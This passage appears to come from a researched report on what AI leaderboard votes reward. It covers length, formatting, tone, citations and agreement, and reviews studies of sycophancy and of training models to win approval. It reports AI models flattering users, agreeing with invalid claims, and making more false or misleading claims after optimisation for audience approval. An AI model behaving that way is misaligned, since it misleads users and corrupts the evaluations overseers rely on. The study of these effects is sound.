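Little public evidence shows that appreciation scores changed what British broadcasters made. The BBC was free to act on them because its British channels did not need advertising income. Commercial channels had less reason to, since advertisers still paid for audience size. The scores also depend on what viewers know. People who loved *Twenty-One* in 1957 would probably have given it nine out of ten because they did not know the quiz was rigged.

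## What leaderboard votes reward in length, formatting and tone

People who vote on AI answers tend to choose longer ones, with more formatting and a warmer tone. Researchers can study this more directly than television viewing, because an arena stores both answers along with the vote. Working out how much voters are responding to presentation is much harder, since the longer and better organised answer may also be the better one.

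### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024, when the research group was still running Arena. It describes one model that gives accurate but terse answers, and another that is less reliable but writes at length with attractive formatting. An ordinary Bradley-Terry score combines these strengths in a single number. Style control estimates them separately, in five steps:

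1. Count the tokens in each answer (the words and pieces of words that models process), along with its headings, list items and bold phrases.
2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). For lengths of 520 and 500 tokens this is 0.02, while for 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33.
3. Rescale these differences so that 1 means one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary from battle to battle.
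4. Find the model scores and style effects that together best fit the votes.
5. Rank the models by their scores, leaving out the style effects.

The formula is the ordinary one multiplied by a factor for style:

```
odds that A beats B = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400) × e^(γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)
```

Each z is the rescaled difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is that feature's coefficient, estimated from the votes. If the answers have the same measured style, every z is zero, the extra factor is 1, and only the models' scores matter.

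LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. This means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% better odds of winning (e^0.249 is about 1.28), equivalent to 43 rating points. If model A beats model B 60% of the time, it leads by 70 points. If A's answers are also usually one standard deviation longer, style control subtracts 43 of those points for length, leaving A 27 points ahead. With equally long answers, A's predicted win rate would be 54%.

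The adjustment can separate the effect of length from that of the model because a model's answers vary in length. If A does better against B when its answer is unusually long, the adjustment attributes some of that improvement to length. It then uses the same estimate to correct for A's usual length. This assumes that voters reward extra text equally whether a model pads every answer or writes more only when the answer has more content.

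### How the adjustment changed Arena's rankings

LMSYS developed style control partly because some rankings seemed wrong. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people found better in practice. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth. xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

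Length had by far the largest coefficient. Lists, headings and bold text were worth only 3 to 5 points each per standard deviation. But when LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with more list items also tend to be longer. Because the calculation splits the effect between features that usually appear together, a small coefficient does not prove that voters ignore a feature.

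In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and tone. They used an AI model to classify the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The table gives their coefficients.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| List items | 0.020 |
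| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |

Length still mattered most. Emojis had almost no link with votes once the other features were included, which counts against Goedecke's idea that they help an answer win. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this figure is not adjusted for model or length. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A tone that suits the request may therefore matter more than constant cheerfulness.

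Adjusting for tone as well as formatting lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard, and raised Claude 3.7. This adjustment did not measure flattery, because the classifier did not take into account what users had said and so could not be used to tell whether the praise was deserved.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to ordinary scores in August 2025, because style had different effects on answers based on web searches. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct two other biases in battles it had inserted into ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier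 part of the conversation. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

The choice of default can matter a great deal. In 2024, one standard deviation of extra length was worth 43 points, while in November 2026, 29 points separated first place from twelfth. The value of length may have changed since 2024, though LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, found the style coefficients fairly stable over time.

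Style control doesn't change the votes, so a company that trains a model on raw preference data may still teach it to write at length. Developers can also raise a model's rank through any feature that style control doesn't adjust for.

### Length and formatting in other votes

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard closer to ordinary use than Arena, so it partly tests Goedecke's doubts about Arena's voters. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, collected votes from people already chatting in its own app. The app occasionally offered them a second answer from another model, with both models' names hidden. About 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer, so most were not enthusiasts.

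These users also preferred longer answers. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to write long answers, fell from first to fourth after Scale AI adjusted for style, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat moved up to first.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, and it included loading time in its style control. Adjusting for loading time can remove quality as well as style, because models that reason before answering are slower, and Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude did better on difficult questions. That adjustment alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and part of the drop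 may have been a penalty for better reasoning.

Liu (2026) tested how well style alone could predict votes, using 98,000 battles from data released by LMArena. The test used 11 features, such as word count and bold text, and no information about what the answers meant. Given one battle a model won and one it lost, a prediction based on these features would identify the win 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

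Liu then looked at models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Knowing which models were competing predicted the winner only 53% of the time, while knowing the style of their answers predicted it 58.5% of the time. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched is too strong, because 58.5% is only modestly better than guessing, and equally good models don't give equally good answers to every question. The model that knew more about a particular subject may also have written more about it.

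Huang and colleagues collected votes on models that ten AI agents had trained from the same starting point. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes overall, 57% when the two answers were within about 20% of each other in length, and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. The lowest-rated model gave answers of fewer than 150 characters (roughly 25 words) about a fifth of the time. People who voted against those answers may well have wanted more information.

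*SocialArena* (2026) found almost no preference for length in role-play, where the longer reply won 51% of comparisons. The human judges had detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, which may have made them pay closer attention to content. But the median difference in length was only three tokens, so they had hardly any extra length to reward.

### The French votes

The most detailed study of presentation, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which users chose a winner. The votes came from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The researchers reconstructed what each user had seen before voting, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

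The analysis fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 116 AI models and added presentation features in stages. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning increased when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
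| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emojis | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (could be chance) | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8% |

The estimate for bold text falls as more features are added, because heavily formatted answers usually also have headings, lists and more text. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. The smaller sample did not cause the fall to 11.0%, because the estimate for bold among those same votes was 20.4% with formatting alone.

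Odds can be converted to points by taking a logarithm:

```
points = 400 × log₁₀(odds multiplier)

19.0% better odds:  400 × log₁₀(1.19) ≈ 30 points
11.0% better odds:  400 × log₁₀(1.11) ≈ 18 points
```

Between two equally rated models, an 18-point advantage means winning about 52.6% of votes instead of 50%.

The effect of bold text was only about 3 points in LMSYS's 2024 analysis, a sixth of the French figure, but the two studies measure differences in different ways, so the gap doesn't show how much more French voters care about bold. Suppose the two answers have 40 and 30 bold phrases in one battle, and 10 and zero in another. Zilinskas and colleagues' formatting analysis treats both as a difference of ten. LMSYS uses the relative difference, which is 0.14 in the first battle and 1 in the second. The size of a standard deviation also depends on the models being compared, and is larger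 on a site where some models use a lot of bold and others use none.

Coefficients can also be unstable when the method stays the same. Huang and colleagues followed LMSYS's approach in two rounds of voting, with about 800 usable votes in the first and 1,100 in the second. The coefficient for bold fell from 0.223 to −0.007, while the coefficient for length rose from 0.169 to 0.394. The models had changed between the rounds, and with so few votes the calculation could easily have attributed one feature's effect to another.

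Vocabulary variety had the strongest positive link with votes in the full French analysis. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words, which hardly depends on answer length. Greater variety may reflect livelier writing, but technical terms and specific details also increase it, so it could equally reflect substance.

Extra length was associated with a larger advantage when answers were short. In battles with shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% better odds of winning, compared with 6.3% in battles with longer answers. This is consistent with voters wanting a complete answer but gaining little from further text, as are the poor results of very short answers in Huang and colleagues' study.

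Bold text mattered much less in conversations with more than one user message. With all features included, it improved the odds of winning by 15.8% in single-message battles and 3.1% in longer ones. The effect of vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Voters may rely on formatting when they have seen little of a model, and on how well it follows instructions once they have seen more. But people choose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may simply involve different tasks or more attentive users.

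The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell furthest, by 48 places, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose furthest, by 43. The public Compar:IA leaderboard uses a simpler adjustment and a different set of votes. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th on that leaderboard without style control and first with it, while Mistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, fell from second to 28th.

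These changes make the ranking more plausible to anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model, but that doesn't validate the adjustment, because the expectation came from outside the data. The same is true of LMSYS's 2024 ranking, which users may have found more convincing because Claude went up.

### Whether better answers also look better

If better models tend to write longer and better organised answers, style control penalises them for good work. LMSYS acknowledged this problem from the start. For example, a model that works through a reasoning question step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right.

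Formatting can be useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with about 12,000 participants, which found that headings, highlighting and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they learned. Those studies used teaching materials, so the results may not apply to choosing between chatbot answers, but they are a reason not to dismiss a preference for headings as superficial.

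The French voters also seem to have preferred formatting that suited the task. Code blocks improved the odds by 13.1% for programming requests and reduced them by 6.1% for writing requests. Bold text was linked to more votes in most kinds of task, but not in translation, where there is little reason to emphasise words that the original did not. These results are tentative, because the researchers sorted requests using simple keyword rules and could not classify about a third of them.

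Zilinskas and colleagues then compared their rankings with tests that do not depend on votes. If formatting mainly distracts voters from substance, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to the models' measured capabilities. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They mainly used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and included 38 of the models.

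| Compar:IA ranking | Rank correlation with the Epoch index |
|---|---|
| Raw votes | 0.717 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.703 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.635 |

Adjusting for formatting did not bring the ranking closer to the index, and it slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with six other tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Huang and colleagues found a similar result for their ten models. The correlation between votes and progress on benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

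These results count against the view that an adjusted ranking automatically measures ability better, but they do not show that the raw ranking is better. The difference between 0.717 and 0.703 is small, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 0.079 to a rise of 0.054. The six other tests add little certainty because they reuse the same votes and many of the same models. The Epoch comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it cannot show whether their large moves on the public leaderboard were improvements.

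Raw votes could also match capability for the wrong reason. Suppose the companies with the strongest models also put the most work into formatting. Voters who looked only at formatting would rank the models in roughly the right order, and removing the effect of formatting would make the ranking look worse. The ranking would stop matching capability as soon as a company with a weaker model learned to format just as well.

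Capability tests are also an imperfect check on everyday accuracy. A model can answer science questions very well and still invent a detail in a biography, and a test with fixed answers doesn't measure how clearly a model explains things. A ranking could therefore move further from the Epoch index while becoming a better guide to which models give reliable everyday advice, or move closer to it while becoming a worse guide.

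### Testing presentation separately

An experiment could settle much of this by changing an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same. An arena would randomly show some users the original answer, with its headings and bold text, and others the same words as plain paragraphs, each against the same rival answer. If the formatted version won more often, the markup must have caused the difference. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them two years later.

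The trial would need about 11,500 decisive votes, a tiny fraction of those on Arena's text leaderboard, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 52.6%, the size of the French estimate for bold text. Researchers could run it in both short and long conversations to see whether formatting loses influence as users learn more about the models.

Length would be harder to test, because removing sentences usually removes information. Editors could shorten each answer by cutting only repetition and pleasantries, and independent readers could check that nothing useful was lost. If voters still preferred the longer version, they would be rewarding padding.

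To find out whether voters were right to prefer the formatted version, the researchers would also need to test how well people understood what they read, or give them a task to complete with it. The extra votes would be rewarding something useful if readers of the formatted version also did better on these tests, and would reflect a preference for appearance if they did no better.

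## Whether voters catch errors and reward flattery

A voter who likes headings may still pick the more accurate answer. Researchers have tested this by checking votes against the facts and by planting errors in answers, and found that people often miss mistakes, especially in long or confident answers. The evidence on flattery is mixed. Overall, Arena voters only slightly prefer answers that agree with them, but the preference is much stronger when they are wrong about a moral or personal matter.

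### Votes checked against the facts

Surge AI, which sells evaluations that compete with Arena's, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said she speaks it when she arrives in Oz. In the other, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area (117 square inches, compared with about 64).

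These examples show that false answers sometimes win, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge AI provides no data and does not say how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how it counted ties. If every vote had a winner and the reviewers always picked one too, coin tosses would produce 50% disagreement. Arena's votes would then be no better than coin tosses, which is hard to believe because votes on similar sites agree fairly well with capability tests. If reviewers could also call a tie, many of the disagreements may have been minor.

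Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, describe a smaller check more fully. Three experts judged a sample of 100 votes on AI models that search the web and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time. The margin of error is at least nine points either way. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only the user knows what they wanted from the answer. The researchers include two of Arena's founders, so they have an interest in the result too.

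Surge AI also says that voters skim the answers for two seconds. On their own arena, Huang and colleagues discarded unreliable votes, including those cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. They kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes in the first round and 1,319 of 1,444 in the second, so at most 23% and 9% were cast too quickly. Voters also passed 261 of 269 attention checks, in which one answer was off topic. But some of the voters were attending an AI research conference, and an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a wrong date.

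A small fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found more typical mistakes. In most of the conversations, users asked for recommendations, emotional support or opinions. Only 12 of the answers checked contained factual claims, and nine of those had an error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users chose the option with the most mistakes, and another dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but the last case shows that a voter can reject a correct answer because they are sure it is false.

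### Planted errors

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct and others had deliberate mistakes in fact, spelling or grammar, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The major factual errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

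The researchers paid 377 crowd workers to compare the answers and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The table converts the resulting Elo scores into expected win rates for the correct answer, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts |
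|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against one minor error | 52% | 54% |
| Correct answer against several minor errors | 58% | 69% |
| Correct answer against several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer against long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |

Crowd workers slightly preferred correct answers to answers of the same length with major errors. If everyone who noticed the errors chose the correct answer and everyone else chose at random, a win rate of 59% would mean that about 19% of the workers noticed, compared with 65% of the experts. In the earlier toy example, a developer who cared only about votes stopped working on accuracy when fewer than a third of voters noticed it.

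In the last row, crowd workers preferred long answers with major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee, to short correct ones. They scored the long answers 1,025 and the short ones 970, while experts scored them 892 and 1,029.

The experts' scores are less certain because they come from only 200 comparisons. The crowd workers were paid to judge other people's questions, while Arena users choose their own and may know more about the subject. But the errors today's models make are probably more like the minor ones in the first row, which even the experts rarely caught.

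Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 a better judge of accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements. The result suggests that the workers had not noticed the errors, because if they had noticed them but cared more about other things, a separate question about accuracy should have helped.

### Confident answers

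A confident tone can make errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave AI models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

Crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a chatbot to admit uncertainty, because people may take the admission as a sign that it is wrong.

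Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Good answers may also sound more confident, so this does not show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. The comparison of missed errors is better evidence, although the researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers.

Hosking and colleagues also measured how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. People can see a refusal immediately, but to catch a factual error they have to know the fact already or look it up.

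### Citations that do not support the claim

Voters may treat citations as a sign of quality without opening them to check the facts. Between March and May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers then had an AI model read the cited pages from about 800 conversations and decide whether each page supported the claim it was cited for.

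In the Bradley-Terry analysis, voters rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as citations that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so there was no clear sign that voters punished them.

This is a correlation, and a claim can be true even if the cited page does not support it. Many of the irrelevant citations were about a related subject or supported slightly less than the answer claimed. Answers with more citations may also have contained more information. Still, if voters had regularly opened the links, supporting citations should have had a clearer advantage over irrelevant ones.

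The same study contains some evidence that voters do reward better information. Miroyan and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena, one with web search and one without. Over 544 battles the two versions did about equally well, but voters preferred the version with search when they had asked for a fact. The citations were hidden, so voters could not have been responding to them. They may have recognised accurate answers or liked the precise dates and figures that a search provides.

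### Agreement in Arena votes

Sycophancy is difficult to count because agreement is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to assess the user's claims as well as the answers. The grader gave each claim one of seven labels:

- Valid: accurate and well supported.
- Partially valid: true in part, but missing important context.
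- Invalid: contradicted by the evidence.
- Unsupported: a factual claim without enough evidence behind it.
- Contested: a claim on which experts or reasonable people disagree.
- Religious or value-based: a claim that evidence cannot settle.
- Unverifiable: a personal experience, such as being shouted at by a boss.

The grader also placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. Combining the two showed whether an answer had agreed with a claim it should have corrected. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test answers. In all 24 mismatches, the grader marked agreement as inappropriate and the majority did not, so it probably overstates how common the problem is.

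The researchers applied this method to three sets of preference data. Besides Arena votes, they used HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers for Anthropic chose the more helpful answer, and Community Alignment, in which people in five countries chose among four answers.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
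| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The Arena figures come from 12,759 cases in which the user had made a claim. In most of them the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time.

The gap also depended on the kind of claim and on whether the user seemed open to criticism. The next table shows some of the differences, in percentage points.

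| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, user not open to criticism | +21.8 | +19.3 | +8.6 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid, user open to criticism | −3.5 | +6.7 | +4.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak because the overall gaps are small and ties are common. They call it localised because it appears only for some kinds of claim, often where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that models do not simply learn flattery from preference data.

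This conclusion fits the three datasets combined better than it fits Arena alone. In the paper's main breakdown by type of claim, Arena's largest gap was 23.4 points, for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement is least appropriate. That gap means the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the votes that weren't ties, or about 74% if ties were as common as in the Arena data overall. One of the paper's examples of a moral claim comes from a tenant who felt entitled to post bad reviews of a negligent landlord from several fake accounts, and a model that objected might lose that user's vote.

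Some of these voters may have wanted politeness rather than agreement, because the scale rates a gentle correction as more agreeable than a blunt one. Across all the Arena cases, the effect is much smaller on a stricter measure that counts only inappropriate agreement. Only the winner agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of these cases, and only the loser in 8.8%. The paper does not report this measure for invalid moral claims.

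Voters reacted more strongly to the opposite mistake, when a model wrongly challenged the user. Only the loser did this in 6.3% of cases, and only the winner in 2.2%. Agreeable models may therefore do well partly because they are less likely to contradict people who are right.

Flattering people who are wrong about personal disputes would probably not raise a model's overall Arena score much, because only 18% of the graded Arena conversations included a moral or interpersonal claim, and only some of those claims were invalid. The votes could do more harm as training data, if a model learned from them to agree with users in general.

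Community Alignment's results suggest that how people judge agreement may depend on how researchers ask them. However, its users also made different kinds of claim and its answers were more alike, so the method of collection may not explain the whole difference. Some of the researchers did this work at Meta and also helped create Community Alignment, so an independent check would be useful.

### Flattery in conversation

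In experiments, people tend to like a flattering chatbot when they talk to it about their own lives. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), tested imagined and live conversations about personal conflicts. Participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and trusted the sycophantic model's ability and integrity more.

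Votes alone cannot show whether people enjoy agreement or take it as a sign of accuracy, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides some evidence for enjoyment. In a three-week trial, 1,364 people discussed personal problems with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one were more inclined to ask an AI for advice, relative to friends and family. The change was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and was linked to feeling understood and being in a better mood, but not to feeling more certain.

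More flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of an OpenAI model by varying its instructions, and had 200 people each discuss political topics with one version. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a false answer. The ratings in the table are out of five.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction | Trust |
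|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.41 | 4.26 |
| Told to flatter strongly | 8.7% | No significant difference from no instructions | No significant difference from no instructions |

The most accurate version was the least popular, but people did not significantly prefer either a strongly or a mildly flattering version to the model's normal one. The normal version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. A company may therefore lose approval by making such a model less agreeable, but gain little by making it more agreeable.

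Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their experiment does not show that people prefer false answers. Their instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so a model that corrected people more warmly might have kept their approval. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed small differences.

Arena conversations are usually short, so a model has little information about the user before the vote. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user. Adding the profile just before that user's question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. Adding a profile of a different person made little difference. Chatbots that store information about their users may therefore flatter them more than models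 do in Arena battles.

### People compared with automated judges

Companies also use AI models to judge answers, because they are cheaper and faster than people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of judge in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had an AI model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

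People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while the AI models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Reward models, which are trained to score answers by predicting human preferences, were closer to people on flattery, but they chose the padded answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. People preferred the version with more jargon only 21% of the time, but they favoured lists about as much as the reward models did.

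The participants disliked extra length that added little, which suggests that when longer answers win on Arena, as they usually do, voters are often rewarding the extra content. However, the participants had passed a test for AI rating work and had to explain each choice, so they probably read more carefully than most Arena voters.

The flattery result is also limited because participants were judging answers to someone else's opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy. People may welcome being told their own question is insightful but find the same praise silly when it is given to a stranger. This could explain why participants were neutral about flattery here, while those in Cheng's experiments preferred it.

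The instructions given to automated judges can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model using these rules, and other copies using rules that favoured the opposite qualities.

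After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second group 36.9%. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. The researchers deliberately chose qualities likely to encourage agreement, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. But the experiment shows that a company could make a model more sycophantic without using any human votes.

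### Whether voters become harder to please

Voters may become more demanding as they get used to better models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models that stayed the same throughout, so new versions could not explain a change in the votes on a given pair.

For the same pair of models, the share of voters who marked both answers as bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Neither harder questions nor changes to the website explained the increase.

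Arena's voters therefore became harder to please, but not necessarily better at judging accuracy. During 2024, when they chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. But "stronger" here means having a higher score from votes, so a model could count as stronger because of its style. Chen and colleagues also could not tell whether voters had higher expectations or were reading more closely.

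The share of votes marking both answers as bad hardly changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, although the models improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would have beaten an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. This suggests that voters' standards rose. Higher standards put only limited pressure on developers, however, because marking both answers as bad does not favour either model in the ranking. Researchers could repeat Wu and Aji's experiment with the same flawed answers to find out whether voters have also become better at catching errors.

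## Experiments that train models to win approval

Studies of votes show what people reward, but not how those rewards change a model trained on them. Researchers can test this by training a model to win approval and then checking whether its claims are true. Most of these experiments found more false or unsupported claims after training. The increase ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to several extra made-up claims per conversation. Its size seems to depend on how strongly the training favoured approval and whether the judges could check the facts.

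### Learning from a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. Each model has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading chatbots have. The paper's title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

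For the sales task, training worked like this:

1. The model read an Amazon product description and wrote two sales pitches, with instructions to stay true to the description.
2. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers and chose a pitch as each of them. The customers had short biographies, including those of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The researchers kept the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other.
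4. They trained the model to write more like the winners.

The other two tasks worked the same way, with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and posts based on news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

GPT-4o then checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the statements and posts for disinformation. The table shows the share of messages it flagged. The gains are win rates against the untrained model, in percentage points above 50%.

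| Task and model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training on winners | Win-rate gain | Flagged after training on winners and comments | Win-rate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | +0.1 | 1.27% | +0.5 |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6.3 | 2.60% | +5.9 |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | +2.4 | 7.23% | +3.0 |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +4.2 | 6.41% | +4.9 |
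| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | +5.4 | 4.79% | +7.5 |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | +2.8 | 5.53% | +2.4 |

The largest gain, 7.5 percentage points, would be valuable on a leaderboard. A model that wins 57.5% of its battles against another model is rated about 53 points higher on Arena's scale, which is more than the gap between first and twelfth place in November 2026.

### How much less truthful the models became

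The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. After training, Qwen still invented figures less often than Llama did before training, and Llama's rate fell with training.

Percentage changes exaggerate the overall effect because Qwen's starting rates were so low. El and Zou averaged the four percentage changes on the social media task and got a rise of 71%, but averaging the rates themselves gives a rise of about 11%, from 4.7% to 5.2% of posts. The 57% rise in Qwen's sales misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o's own judgement varied by almost as much, since it flagged 0.68% of the untrained model's pitches on one run and 0.98% on another.

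The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, also pairs results from different experiments. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama trained on winners alone, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from the version that also used comments. For elections, the mismatch understates the harm, because the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, when Llama's own rise was 26.2%.

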